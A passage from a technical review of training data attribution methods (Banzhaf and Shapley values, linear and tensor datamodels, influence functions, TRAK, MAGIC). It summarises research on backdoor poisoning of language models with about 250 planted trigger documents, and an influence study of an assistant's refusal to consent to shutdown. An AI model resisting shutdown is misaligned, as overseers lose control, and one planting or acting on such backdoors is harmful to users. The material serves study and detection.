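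A stable ranking can still be a poor one. In another test, 10 per cent of the data was mislabelled, and Wang and Jia flagged the 10 per cent with the lowest values. On CIFAR-10, with a different network, the Banzhaf value gave an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.22, against 0.15 for the Shapley value and about 0.10 for guessing. Over 13 datasets, the Banzhaf value beat the Shapley value on eight, tied on one and lost on four. Some losses were large, such as on a fraud dataset, where the Banzhaf value scored 0.47 and the Shapley value 0.65.

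### Why equal weights give the largest ranking margin

Wang and Jia also prove a stability theorem that does not depend on an estimator. It concerns what they call the "safety margin", which we call the ranking margin because it is unrelated to AI safety.

Let R be any set of units that excludes units i and j. Suppose that, for every size of R, adding i gives an output that is on average at least d higher than adding j. A disturbance changes the outcome function v(S) by some amount for each of the 2ⁿ subsets S, and its size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ranking margin is the size of the smallest disturbance that can make i and j tie or swap places in the ranking, for the least favourable outcome function that meets the condition on d.

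In any semivalue, the difference between the two units' values is

the sum, over all R, of f(R) × [v(R ∪ {i}) − v(R ∪ {j})],

where f(R) = p(|R|) + p(|R| + 1) and p is the weight that the semivalue gives to marginal effects. Changing an output alters this difference in proportion to f(R). The smallest disturbance that closes the gap therefore concentrates on the outputs with the largest weights, and its size is the gap divided by the square root of 2 × the sum of f(R)². In the least favourable case the average difference is exactly d at every size, so

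ranking margin = d × (sum of f(R)) / √(2 × sum of f(R)²).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is largest when f(R) is the same for every R, as it is for the Banzhaf value. If some subsets had larger weights than others, a small disturbance concentrated on those subsets could change the comparison more. With leave-one-out, the comparison of i and j depends on only two outputs, and changing each by d/2 can produce a tie.

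The margin is d/√2 for leave-one-out and d × 2^((n−3)/2) for the Banzhaf value. Wang and Jia give figures that are √2 times larger, because in their proof they count only one of the two outputs that each weight multiplies. The error is the same for every semivalue, so it does not affect the comparison. With 100 documents, the Shapley value's margin is about 70 times that of leave-one-out, and the Banzhaf value's is about 560 trillion times as large as leave-one-out's. With three documents, the Shapley and Banzhaf margins are equal, because the two values then always give the same ranking.

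Other semivalues can match the Banzhaf value in having the largest margin. A semivalue that counted only marginal effects on even-sized subsets would have the same margin, because f(R) would again be constant. Wang and Jia reasonably dismiss such values, since there is no natural reason to treat odd and even sizes differently.

### What the theorem means for a real experiment

The factor of 560 trillion overstates the practical benefit. Seed noise with a standard deviation of s in each of the 2ⁿ outputs has a total size of about s × 2^(n/2), so it grows exponentially with the number of documents, as the Banzhaf margin does. The noise is smaller than the margin only if s is less than about 0.35d. If rates vary between seeds by 10 points, the theorem guarantees a ranking only when one document raises the rate by at least 28 points more than the other at every subset size. Hardly any pair of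 documents in a large training set will differ by that much.

The guarantee is so demanding because it covers the worst possible disturbance. Wang and Jia defend this choice by arguing that the real distribution of the noise is hard to derive even for a one-variable linear regression, and that software bugs or attacks could also disturb the outputs. Ordinary seed noise is much less harmful because most of it cancels. If the noise is independent across outputs, the ranking margin divided by s is the number of standard errors between the two units' values. The theorem is therefore relevant to ordinary noise too, but only for an experiment with a run for each of the 2ⁿ subsets.

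When both methods use m runs in total, regression's advantage over leave-one-out is much smaller. If an experimenter divides the runs equally among the n leave-one-out sets, the difference between two leave-one-out effects has a standard error of s√(2n/m). If the documents' effects are additive, the difference between two regression slopes has a standard error of s√(8/m). The regression's standard error is therefore smaller by a factor of √n/2, which is 5 for 100 documents and about 22 for 2,000. This gain is still a good reason to use regression, and it arises because every run helps estimate every document's effect.

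The theorem also does not cover many of the comparisons that matter most to an investigator. It applies only if i has the larger average effect at every subset size. Document A and a gardening document do not meet this condition, because adding A changes nothing when all the other documents, including A's near-duplicate B, are present. Documents D and E from the earlier example, which the Banzhaf and Shapley values rank differently, do not meet it either, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer either ranking.

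A large ranking margin also doesn't ensure that a value is large enough to detect. In the earlier example, each of the ten near-duplicates has a Banzhaf value of 0.12 points, which is about a quarter of a standard error with 2,000 runs and seed noise of 10 points. At an inclusion probability of 0.1, each copy's value is 23 points, or about 15 standard errors. The weighted Banzhaf value for that probability has a smaller ranking margin than the ordinary one, but estimating it would identify all ten documents.

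### Whether an effect stands out from the noise

A slope estimates an average effect over seeds, and its standard error measures the precision of that estimate. Someone who plans to delete documents and retrain needs both numbers to predict how the new model will behave on average. Some researchers argue that the average is not enough.

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, treat the effect of a training example as a random variable. They regard models trained with different seeds as draws from a probability distribution, which in Bayesian statistics describes uncertainty about a model's parameters. They trained small image classifiers with and without each training image and recorded the change in loss on every test image. For each training set, they used ten seeds and kept the last five checkpoints of each run, which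 gave 50 models. They then computed a p-value for each pair of training and test images, which is the probability of a change in loss at least as large as the one observed if the training image had no effect.

| Training data | Mean p-value, initial parameters vary | Mean p-value, only the order of the data varies |
|---|---|---|
| 150 handwritten digits | 0.331 | 0.025 |
| 500 CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.692 | 0.487 |

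In most of these settings, a typical leave-one-out effect was too small to detect. In most of their experiments, Nguyen and colleagues found some pairs with a consistent effect, and they recommend trusting attributions only for such pairs. Anyone following this advice should allow for the number of tests, because about 6,750 of the 135,000 pairs in the digit experiment would have a p-value below 0.05 even if no image had any effect.

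The p-values are questionable. Their average of 0.692 is suspiciously high, since a correct test would give an average of 0.5 if no image had any effect. The test compares every model trained with an image to every model trained without it, and treats these 2,500 comparisons as separate observations even though there are only 100 models. This makes the p-values too small. But both groups of models appear to start from the same ten sets of initial parameters, and ignoring this pairing makes the p-values too large. Comparing models that share a seed could have detected smaller effects.

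The experiment closest to fine-tuning a language model used a vision transformer with LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added parameters. Even when only the order of the data varied, the mean p-value on the digits was 0.786, compared with 0.025 for the smallest network. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that more complex models amplify the noise. But the p-value could also be high because the transformer depended less on any single image.

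A p-value also depends on the number of runs, since with enough of them even a tiny effect becomes significant. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *F-INE*, define influence in a way that avoids this. Imagine training many models with a document and many without it. If someone saw the output of just one of these models, how reliably could they tell which group it came from? When both groups of outputs are normally distributed with the same spread, the answer depends only on

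μ = difference in mean output / standard deviation between seeds.

In the example, deleting the refusals in C from a training set of A, B and C raises the rate from 20 to 60 per cent. With a standard deviation of 10 points, this 40-point rise gives μ a size of 4. Someone who guessed that C was missing whenever the rate exceeded 40 per cent would be wrong about 2 per cent of the time. More runs would give a more precise estimate of μ but would not make μ larger.

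Panda and colleagues also give an example in which two data points have the same average effect on accuracy. Removing one always changes accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing the other changes it by 1 point in a tenth of the runs and otherwise has no effect. Someone who trains once will probably notice only the first change, and someone who trains many models and keeps the best may care more about the second. Similarly, a document that makes one model in ten very harmful could have the same average effect as one that makes every model slightly worse, and a regression on the harmful-answer rate could not then distinguish them. An investigator worried about rare bad runs can fit a second regression to the same runs, with an output that is 1 if the rate exceeds some threshold and 0 otherwise.

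Panda and colleagues nevertheless reduce influence to the single number μ. They argue that because training consists of many small steps, the two groups become as easy to tell apart as two normal distributions, by a version of the central limit theorem. But their result about combining steps gives only an upper limit on how easy it is to tell the final models apart. It does not show that the final outputs are normally distributed, and in their own example of a rare effect, the outputs would not be.

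Measuring μ directly would require retraining the model hundreds of times, so the proposed method, f-INE, estimates it from gradients recorded during a single run. At many points in training, f-INE measures how well the gradient for a test example matches the gradient of a batch that contains the document and that of a batch that doesn't. It uses variation between these points in place of variation between retrained models, and it never trains a model without the document.

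Panda and colleagues added 50 instructions biased against Joe Biden to a set of instructions and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on it. The top fifth of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60 per cent of the biased instructions, compared with 44 per cent for LESS, an earlier gradient method. f-INE's scores also varied 64 per cent less across three seeds, relative to their averages. The method is therefore useful for finding planted documents, but this experiment did not test whether μ matches the difference that retraining would show.

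### Attributing a single run

An investigator may instead want to explain one model that a company has already released, which means holding everything random in training fixed. *Accelerated Shapley Value Approximation for Data Evaluation* (Watson, Kujawa and colleagues, 2023) describes one way to do this for the Shapley value, which is to train on each subset in the order of the original run, skipping data points that aren't in the subset.

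Fixing the order can also help estimate an average over many orders. To estimate a marginal effect, Watson and colleagues train one model with data point i and one without it, using the same order and leaving a gap where i would have been, and average the difference over several orders. If the order shifts both models' outputs in the same direction, much of the noise cancels in the difference. With a correlation of 0.9 between the two outputs, the variance of the difference is a tenth of what it would be with independent seeds.

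Fixing the seed works only if a small change to the data has a small effect on the rest of training. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that in many standard training procedures, an output can change erratically as a single example's weight varies. Removing one gardening document while keeping the seed might then change the rate by 10 points, much as a new seed would. That change would be real for that run, but it would not help predict what happens when other documents are removed. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore limit MAGIC, their gradient-based method for a fixed seed, to training procedures that respond smoothly to such changes, which sometimes requires modifying the procedure first.

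*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) avoids retraining. Its method, In-Run Data Shapley, divides the credit for each step of the actual training run. Each step updates the parameters using a batch of examples. The outcome function for a step is how much the loss on a test example would change if only a given subset of the batch contributed to the update. Because the Shapley value is linear, an example's values for all the steps add up to its value for the whole run.

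Calculating the Shapley value for each step is easy because each update is small. To a first approximation the examples' effects on the loss are additive, and the value of example z at a step is

−(learning rate) × (gradient for z · gradient for the test example).

A negative number means z lowered the loss. A second-order version adds a term for interactions within the batch. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on a large collection of text, the first-order version took barely longer than ordinary training, and the second-order version took about twice as long. They removed the roughly 16 per cent of texts that the second-order version rated as harmful to the model's predictions and trained again. The new model reached the same test loss in about 25 per cent fewer steps.

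The method gives one definite set of values per run, which Wang and colleagues count as an advantage over unstable retraining estimates. But a run with a different seed would give different values. They recommend retraining when the aim is to understand the learning process in general. The method also requires an output with a gradient, so an investigator would have to replace the harmful-answer rate with something like the loss on particular harmful answers. Those answers must be available before training starts, unless someone has saved checkpoints during training.

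Even for the released model, In-Run Data Shapley does not estimate what would have happened without a document. Each step's calculation starts from the parameters that training on the full dataset had produced by then, but training without the document would have led to different ones. The scores therefore depend on the order of the data. Panda and colleagues trained a small network twice on handwritten digits, changing only the positions of two examples of the same digit. TracIn, a gradient method whose ideal form is identical to first-order In-Run Data Shapley, gave one of the examples a high score when it came early and a much lower score when it came late. If document A came early in the released model's training and its near-duplicate B came late, A could get most of the credit for the harmful answers, even though training on B without A would also have produced them.

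## What happens when documents' effects do not add up

The slopes of a linear fit are average marginal effects even when documents interact. But interactions can make the slopes badly misleading when people add them to predict the effect of removing a group of documents, or when they choose to read the documents with the largest slopes first.

### The multilinear expansion

Let zᵢ be 1 if unit i is present and 0 if it is absent. Every outcome function equals exactly one polynomial of the form

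v = c(∅) + the sum of c(i) zᵢ over single units + the sum of c(i, j) zᵢzⱼ over pairs + …,

which continues through triples and larger groups up to one term for all n units together. It has 2ⁿ coefficients, one for each subset. The coefficient of a group G is

c(G) = the sum, over all subsets H of G, of (−1)^(|G| − |H|) × v(H).

For the near-duplicates A and B in the earlier example, this gives 60 − 60 − 60 + 0 = −60. An additive outcome has no terms for combinations of units.

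Consider one term with coefficient c and k units. Adding one of those units changes the term by c if the other k − 1 are all present, and by nothing otherwise. If each unit is present with probability t, the average change is c × t^(k−1). Unit i's average marginal effect is therefore

gᵢ(t) = the sum, over all groups G that contain i, of c(G) × t^(|G| − 1).

Heidari and colleagues call this the marginal-contribution curve. Its value at t = 1 is the leave-one-out effect, its value at t = 1/2 is the Banzhaf value, and its average over all t is the Shapley value. When k units interact, leave-one-out therefore assigns each unit the whole interaction coefficient, Banzhaf assigns it 1/2^(k−1) of the coefficient, and Shapley assigns it 1/k.

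A linear fit leaves the rest of the interaction in the residual. If the outcome consists of a single k-unit term and each unit is present half the time, the slopes explain a share k/(2ᵏ − 1) of the variance. This share is two thirds for a pair, 43 per cent for three units and 1 per cent for ten.

If units interact only in pairs, the slope of unit i at inclusion probability p is its leave-one-out effect minus (1 − p) times the sum of its interactions with the other units. Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, derive a more general approximation of this kind. Because the interactions add up, a thousand of them, each too small to notice, can move a slope far from the leave-one-out effect if most have the same sign. Interactions with mixed signs may cancel, so a slope that stays the same as p changes does not prove that a document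 acts alone.

### Duplicates

Three simple cases cover much of what can go wrong. In each, k documents raise the harmful-answer rate by u points if at least r of them are present, and otherwise do nothing. One of these documents makes a difference only when exactly r − 1 of the others are present, so its average marginal effect is

u × C(k − 1, r − 1) × t^(r−1) × (1 − t)^(k−r).

When r = 1, the documents are duplicates and any one of them is enough to produce the full effect. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber, 2026) proves that each document then has a leave-one-out effect of zero, a Banzhaf value of u/2^(k−1) and a Shapley value of u/k. For ten duplicates, the Shapley values add up to u, the effect of removing all ten, while the Banzhaf values add up to 10u/512, or about 2 per cent of u.

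Saunshi and colleagues give an upper limit on this kind of error. If we use the slopes to predict the average change from deleting a group of g units from a random training subset, the error is at most the square root of the variance that the linear fit leaves unexplained, divided by (1 − p)^(g/2). The error can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the group. With ten duplicates and p = 1/2, it comes within 1 per cent of the limit. The linear fit still looks excellent in absolute terms, because only one run in 1,024 lacks all ten duplicates and the unexplained variance is therefore tiny. But the fit is useless for predicting the effect of deleting all ten, which is the only deletion that would work.

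Duplicates distort rankings too. Suppose that 20 similar documents cause a model's harmful answers about drugs, that two others cause its harmful answers about weapons, and that each group adds the same amount to the overall rate. The Banzhaf value of a weapons document is then 262,144 times that of a drugs document. An investigator who reads from the top of the list will find the weapons documents and almost certainly give up before reaching the drugs documents. With Shapley values the ratio is only ten, but the order is the same.

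Brajovic and colleagues studied how this affects pruning, which means deleting the least valuable training data to save computation. The examples in large clusters have the lowest values, so pruning by value deletes a large cluster down to its last member while smaller clusters are still intact. On CIFAR-10, pruning by Banzhaf value beat random deletion until about half of the data had been deleted. After that, values estimated from 10,000 models did much worse than random deletion, while values estimated from only 1,000 models stayed slightly ahead of it. More accurate estimates should not do worse if the Banzhaf value is the right quantity to prune by. A plausible explanation is that noise in the rougher estimates let a few members of each cluster survive by chance.

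Their remedy keeps a separate value for each pair of training example and test example, instead of averaging over the test examples. It then chooses which training examples to keep, penalising any selection whose values for a single test example add up to more than a set cap. Adding more examples from a well-covered cluster therefore improves the selection little. With 5 per cent of the CIFAR-10 data left, accuracy was 46 per cent, against 33 per cent for pruning by Banzhaf value and 32 per cent for random deletion. The method needs duplicated examples to have detectable values, so Brajovic and colleagues trained each model on only 3 per cent of the data.

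Someone who can recognise duplicates before training can simply merge them. As one unit, the ten copies get the full value of u.

### Documents that only work together

With r = k, the effect appears only when all k documents are present. For example, a model may need three facts to answer a question, each in a different document. The table compares the value of each document among ten duplicates with that among ten such complements, for an effect of 60 points.

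| | Leave-one-out | Banzhaf | Shapley | Slope at p = 0.1 | Slope at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of ten is enough | 0 | 0.12 | 6 | 23 | almost 0 |
| All ten are needed | 60 | 0.12 | 6 | almost 0 | 23 |

The two cases call for opposite actions, but neither the Banzhaf value nor the Shapley value differs between them. Deleting any one of the complements removes the whole effect, whereas deleting nine of the duplicates removes none of it. Estimating slopes at two inclusion probabilities distinguishes the cases, as the last two columns show.

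Real data can combine both patterns. In an example from Heidari and colleagues, a model succeeds only if its training set has at least one unit from the pair {1, 2} and at least one from the pair {3, 4}. All four units have the same Shapley value, so all six two-unit training sets have the same total, even though four succeed and two fail. No choice of weights can give all four successful sets higher totals than both failing sets, because the average total in each group is half the sum of the four units' weights.

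### Thresholds

The third case lies between the other two. Suppose that a training set contains 250 documents that promote some harmful behaviour, and that the behaviour appears only if at least 200 of them are present. A random half of the training set contains about 125 of them, with a standard deviation of 8. Since 200 is more than nine standard deviations above that average, practically no run would show the behaviour. The output would not vary between runs, so the regression would give all 250 documents weights of zero.

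At an inclusion probability of 0.8, the average number present is exactly 200 and the behaviour appears in about half of the runs. If its effect is 60 points, each document's slope is:

| Inclusion probability | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope (points) | 0 | 0.007 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 0.00005 |

With 2,000 runs and seed noise of 10 points, a slope of 3.8 would be about three standard errors from zero, so most of the 250 documents would stand out from irrelevant ones. But this works only in a narrow range of sampling rates, and sampling at 0.9 would miss the documents as completely as sampling at 0.5. The slopes at 0.8 also poorly predict the effect of removing the documents. They add up to about 950 points, but removing all 250 documents lowers the rate by only 60.

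Experiments on data poisoning, in which someone plants documents to give a model a hidden behaviour, suggest that real behaviours can depend on a number of documents in this way. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on text that included documents meant to make them write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 planted documents but succeeded with 250 in every model, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text.

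Fine-tuning showed the same pattern for a more safety-relevant behaviour, answering harmful requests when a trigger was present. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the attack's success depended on the number of planted examples, and raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

This complicates regression on random subsets. Taking a random half of a training set leaves the share of planted documents unchanged but halves their number, which is what matters. If a training set contains 250 planted documents, half-size subsets contain about 125. Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 100, 250 and 500, so their results don't show whether 125 would be enough. If the training set contains 500, half-size subsets contain about 250, which was enough every time, and each document would get a weight near zero because the others suffice without it. Lin and colleagues saw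 this pattern with poisoned photographs, where the output did not change until more than half of the data was missing.

Real thresholds are probably less sharp than the constructed one, which would widen the window. Treating all documents from one source as a unit would also help, because each training subset would then contain either all of an attacker's documents or none of them.

### Detecting interactions

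Experimenters can check the linear fit with little extra compute by comparing its predictions with the actual rates of the original model, trained on none of the documents, and the full model, trained on all of them. If any one of ten duplicates is enough for a 60-point effect, a fit to half-size subsets predicts a rate of about 59 per cent with no documents, but the original model's actual rate is zero. If all ten are needed, the fit predicts about 1 per cent for the full training set, but the actual rate is 60 per cent. In the 200-of-250 example, the prediction for the full set is again off by the whole effect. Training the full model with a few seeds and evaluating the original model once will reveal any of these failures, but not which documents are responsible.

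Saunshi and colleagues' method measures the non-linear share by training pairs of models on overlapping subsets. In a simple version, a coin toss decides whether each document is in the first subset. For the second subset, each document keeps its toss with probability one half and otherwise gets a new one. If the effects are additive, the covariance between the two models' outputs is half of what it would be for identical subsets. Interactions between documents make it less than half.

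In the example with A, B and C, the covariance is 253 for the overlapping subsets and 600 for identical ones, a ratio of 42 per cent. Training noise does not bias the result because the two models in each pair have different seeds.

The method still takes many runs. With seed noise of 10 points, distinguishing 42 per cent from 50 would take well over 1,000 pairs. Saunshi and colleagues avoid some of these runs by using only slight overlaps and fitting a curve to the results. But their estimates for individual images were noisy. When they doubled the degrees of overlap, the new estimates had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the old ones.

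### Datamodels that keep the interactions

The obvious way to extend a linear datamodel is to add a coefficient for every pair of documents. With 1,000 documents, this adds about 500,000 coefficients, and the model still cannot represent ten documents that are harmful only together. Several research groups have looked for more compact formulas.

Heidari and colleagues use products. The effect of ten duplicates is

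u × [1 − (1 − z₁)(1 − z₂) … (1 − z₁₀)],

which has 1,023 terms when multiplied out but is really a constant and one product. The effect of ten complements is a single product, u × z₁z₂ … z₁₀. One of their tensor-network datamodels is therefore a sum of a few such products, with a factor for each unit that takes one value if the unit is present and another if it is absent. With 24 units and four products, that is 192 numbers to fit, instead of one for each of 16.8 million subsets.

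The other main version, a tensor train, gives each unit two small matrices, one for when it is present and one for when it is absent, and multiplies the chosen matrices in a fixed order. For duplicates, 2-by-2 matrices are enough if the copies are next to each other in that order. A threshold needs larger matrices because they have to encode how many units are present. For example, the rule "at least 200 of 250" needs matrices of up to 51 by 51.

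In the arithmetic experiment described earlier, each question depended on two relations that the model had to learn, each taught by three interchangeable groups out of the 24. If the output were 1 when the training subset covered both relations and 0 otherwise, the best linear fit would leave 60 per cent of the variance unexplained. That would account for most of the linear model's error in the table.

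| Datamodel | Error on new subsets, 512 runs | Error on new subsets, 1,024 runs | Error for removing a whole relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.69 | 0.67 | 2.7 |
| Single units and pairs | 0.47 | 0.35 | 2.1 |
| Selected terms up to triples | 0.64 | 0.27 | 6.3 |
| Kernel | 0.39 | 0.26 | 2.1 |
| Sum of products | 0.15 | 0.09 | 1.9 |
| Tensor train | 0.19 | 0.07 | 1.4 |

The first two columns give the squared error as a share of the variance. The last column gives the typical error in the predicted change in the log probability of the right answer after removing all three groups that teach one relation. The tensor train's error on new subsets was 89 per cent below the linear model's. The datamodel in the third row predicted random subsets fairly well but was by far the worst at predicting a targeted removal, so accuracy on random subsets does not guarantee accuracy on the deletions an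 investigator cares about.

Removing one group should change almost nothing here, because two other groups teach the same relation. The linear datamodel's typical error for such removals was 1.18, compared with 0.56 for a prediction based only on the number of groups present. The datamodel's slopes matched each group's average effect across half-size subsets, but not the effect of removing it from the full set.

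The experiment favoured the tensor models in some respects. Heidari and colleagues designed the task to have the structure these models represent compactly, and they supplied the tensor train with an ordering based on which groups taught which relation. An investigator would not have that information. A third tensor format had an error of 0.77, worse than the linear model.

The gain was smaller in the Qwen2-7B fine-tuning experiment, which had ten groups of documents and 88 different subsets. The linear datamodel had an R-squared of 0.579, and adding pairwise terms did not help (0.565). A single sum-of-products model had an R-squared of 0.668, and averaging several raised it to 0.734. Fitting these models is somewhat unreliable, since starting from eight different points and choosing the best fit gave only 0.616.

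Zhang and colleagues use a kernel, as in the fourth row of the table, to predict the output for a new subset from the outputs of subsets already measured. The kernel gives more weight to measured subsets that differ from the new one by fewer units. They don't have to assume which units interact. To save computation, they use gradients to estimate the outputs for the fit instead of retraining. They then compare the predictions with models actually trained on new subsets. Their units are whole training tasks or, in two of the tests, examples in a prompt.

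| Test | Rank correlation, linear | Rank correlation, kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Modular quadratic | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Sentiment examples in a prompt | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Coin-flip examples in a prompt | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Robot tasks, reinforcement learning | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The kernel's lead on modular addition is uncertain, because its result had a standard deviation of 0.12 across repetitions. Zhang and colleagues also found that additivity depends on the training method. On the quadratic task, the linear fit's rank correlation fell to 0.01 during ordinary training, but it stayed roughly constant with two methods that steer a model away from sharply curved regions of the loss. A linear datamodel that works for one training procedure may therefore fail for another on the same documents.

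Zhang and colleagues rank single units by averaging the kernel's predictions over the sampled subsets that contain each unit. When every unit has the same inclusion probability, this gives the same ranking as the weighted Banzhaf values of the fitted function, apart from sampling error. Modeling interactions improves the estimate, but the result is still one number per unit, so it has the same limits as other single-unit scores when units duplicate or complement each other.

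For pre-training data, *GRASP* (Min, Chen and Li, 2026) adds a penalty for redundancy to a gradient-based score for each document. If two documents push a model's parameters in the same direction, the second push usually helps less than the first, so the penalty grows with the similarity between the pushes of every pair of documents in the subset. The penalty is quick to compute because the sum over all pairs equals the squared length of the combined push, minus a term for each document alone.

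Min and colleagues trained a 50-million-parameter model on many subsets of a 10-billion-token collection and compared predicted with measured performance on five benchmarks. GRASP's average rank correlation was 0.361, against 0.174 for the best competing method. None of the competitors was a regression on retrained models, so these results do not show how GRASP compares with a linear datamodel. The gain over GRASP's own additive score was larger, from 0.086 to 0.360. Part of that gain probably does not come from interactions, because some of the added terms are sums over single documents.

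### When a linear fit is good enough

GRASP's advantage depended on how much data was missing. On one of the benchmarks, a set of science questions, the rank correlations were:

| Share of the data kept | 20% | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive score only | −0.29 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| With the added terms | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.21 |

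When the subsets lacked only 1 per cent of the data, the added terms made no difference. Small random deletions rarely remove every copy of a duplicated document, so the documents' effects nearly add up. A linear fit is most reliable for training sets similar to those it was fitted on, so an investigator who plans to delete a small part of the data can sample subsets that each lack a similarly small part. However, such subsets reveal little about duplicates.

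Some outcomes are close to additive over a wider range. On the robot tasks, the linear fit reached 0.76, which left little for a kernel to improve. In a small classification test, Zhang and colleagues found that linear slopes had a correlation of 0.98 with leave-one-out effects from retraining, which would not happen if interactions were strong. Saunshi and colleagues also point out that in Ilyas and colleagues' experiments, the effect of removing images grew in proportion to the number removed, or more slowly. The exponential worst case did not appear, perhaps because the measured output was a margin.

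A linear fit also needs fewer runs, and with few runs the extra coefficients of a richer model can add more error than they remove. In Heidari and colleagues' news-classification experiment, adding pairs to the linear datamodel raised the typical error in the Banzhaf values from 17 to 20 per cent. Kernel SHAP estimated the Shapley values with an error of 12 per cent, far lower than any of the five datamodels. It is also a linear regression, but it uses the Shapley weights. For someone who wants only one number per document, choosing the right weights for the subsets can therefore matter more than modelling the interactions.

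## Gradient approximations to the weights, and how they are scored

Estimating document weights by regression usually takes too many training runs for a language model. Engstrom and colleagues wanted weights for 217 million passages of web text, and even one run per hundred passages would have meant training more than two million models. They used gradients instead, as most research on language models does. A document's gradient describes how small changes to the model's parameters would change the loss on that document, and computing it takes about as much work as one training step on it.

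Gradient methods can score every document using one or a few trained models, but they estimate a different quantity from the Banzhaf value. Like In-Run Data Shapley, they also need a differentiable output, such as the log probability of particular harmful answers, instead of the harmful-answer rate.

### Influence functions and EK-FAC

Give each document a loss weight wᵢ, where 1 means ordinary inclusion and 0 means omission. Training then looks for the parameters θ that minimise

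w₁L₁(θ) + … + wₙLₙ(θ),

where Lᵢ is the loss on document i. At the minimum, θ*, the gradient of this sum is zero. If wᵢ rises slightly, the minimum has to move so that the gradient stays zero. Per unit of wᵢ, it moves by −H⁻¹∇Lᵢ(θ*), where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. The effect on an output f is therefore

influence of i = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇Lᵢ(θ*).

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) leave out the minus sign when they quote this formula in *TRAK*. The omission would make documents that raise an output appear to lower it, but the method they develop has the right signs.

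As a simple example, suppose the model is a single number fitted by least squares to 100 measurements, so its best value is their average. For a measurement 10 units above the average, the formula gives an influence of 10/100, or 0.1. Removing that measurement lowers the average by 10/99, which is almost the same.

For a language model with a billion parameters, H has 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to write down. Older methods computed the product of H⁻¹ and a gradient iteratively, which could take thousands of steps, each needing about as much compute as a gradient. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) instead used an approximation called EK-FAC (Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature). EK-FAC treats each layer separately and builds the layer's part of H from two much smaller matrices, one describing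 the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this takes a few million numbers instead of a trillion. In the paper's tests, EK-FAC was about as accurate as the iterative method and orders of magnitude faster.

Grosse and colleagues, who did much of this work at Anthropic, applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest models anyone had previously applied them to had 300 million. One of the outputs they studied was an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential training sequences shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest model, the most influential sequence was a passage from a novel in which the computer Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and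 the second described a man struggling to survive in a desert.

These results suggest that the larger model drew on stories about survival, but Grosse and colleagues did not test this by removing the stories and retraining. Their calculation also covered only pretraining, although the assistant had been fine-tuned. It included only some of the model's layers, and they searched only a fraction of the pretraining text.

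A more basic problem is that the formula assumes that training reaches a minimum and that the minimum moves smoothly as a loss weight changes. Neural networks usually stop short of a minimum, and a small change in the data can lead them to a different solution. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions predict the results of retraining poorly, and instead interpret them as approximating the proximal Bregman response function. This function describes how the trained model would change if it were trained a little further with a document's loss weight changed, under a penalty for moving far from its current outputs and parameters. They checked EK-FAC against this function but left open how well the function matches the effects of real training.

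### TRAK

TRAK (Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel) avoids the Hessian of the full network by replacing the network with a linear model. Park and colleagues approximate the network's output as a linear function of its parameters near their trained values, with the output's gradients as the input features. If the output is the log-odds of the right answer, training this model amounts to logistic regression, for which statisticians have long had a good approximation to the leave-one-out effect.

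Each gradient has as many entries as the network has parameters. TRAK therefore multiplies it by a random matrix that shortens it to a few thousand numbers while approximately preserving the dot products between gradients. Write φᵢ for the shortened gradient of training example i, φ for that of the output under investigation, and Φ for the table with one row φᵢ per example. The score from one model is

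φᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ × (1 − pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the right answer on example i. ΦᵀΦ does the job of the Hessian but has only a few thousand rows. The last factor is close to zero for examples that the model already predicts confidently, because they barely affect its parameters any more.

TRAK then averages over several models, each trained on a different random subset, and moves every score towards zero by a fixed amount, setting the small ones to exactly zero. This last step resembles the LASSO. Park and colleagues choose the amount by checking predictions against models trained on random subsets, so TRAK still needs some retraining. They report that on small image classifiers and on BERT, an older language model, TRAK predicted the outputs of retrained models about as well as datamodels that used, on average, more than 100 times as much computation. Datamodels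 did best when computation was unlimited, so they call them an oracle.

### Differentiating through the whole run

TRAK and EK-FAC use only gradients from models that have finished training. MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's method for attributing a single run, follows the run step by step. Each step updates the parameters and the optimiser's running averages, and a document's loss weight directly affects every step whose batch contains that document.

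MAGIC starts from the final model and works backwards through the training steps. At each step, it calculates how a small change in the state would have affected the final output, and how the loss weights of the documents in the batch would have changed that state. Adding up these contributions gives the exact derivative of the output with respect to every document's loss weight. The calculation does not need a Hessian or assume that training reached a minimum.

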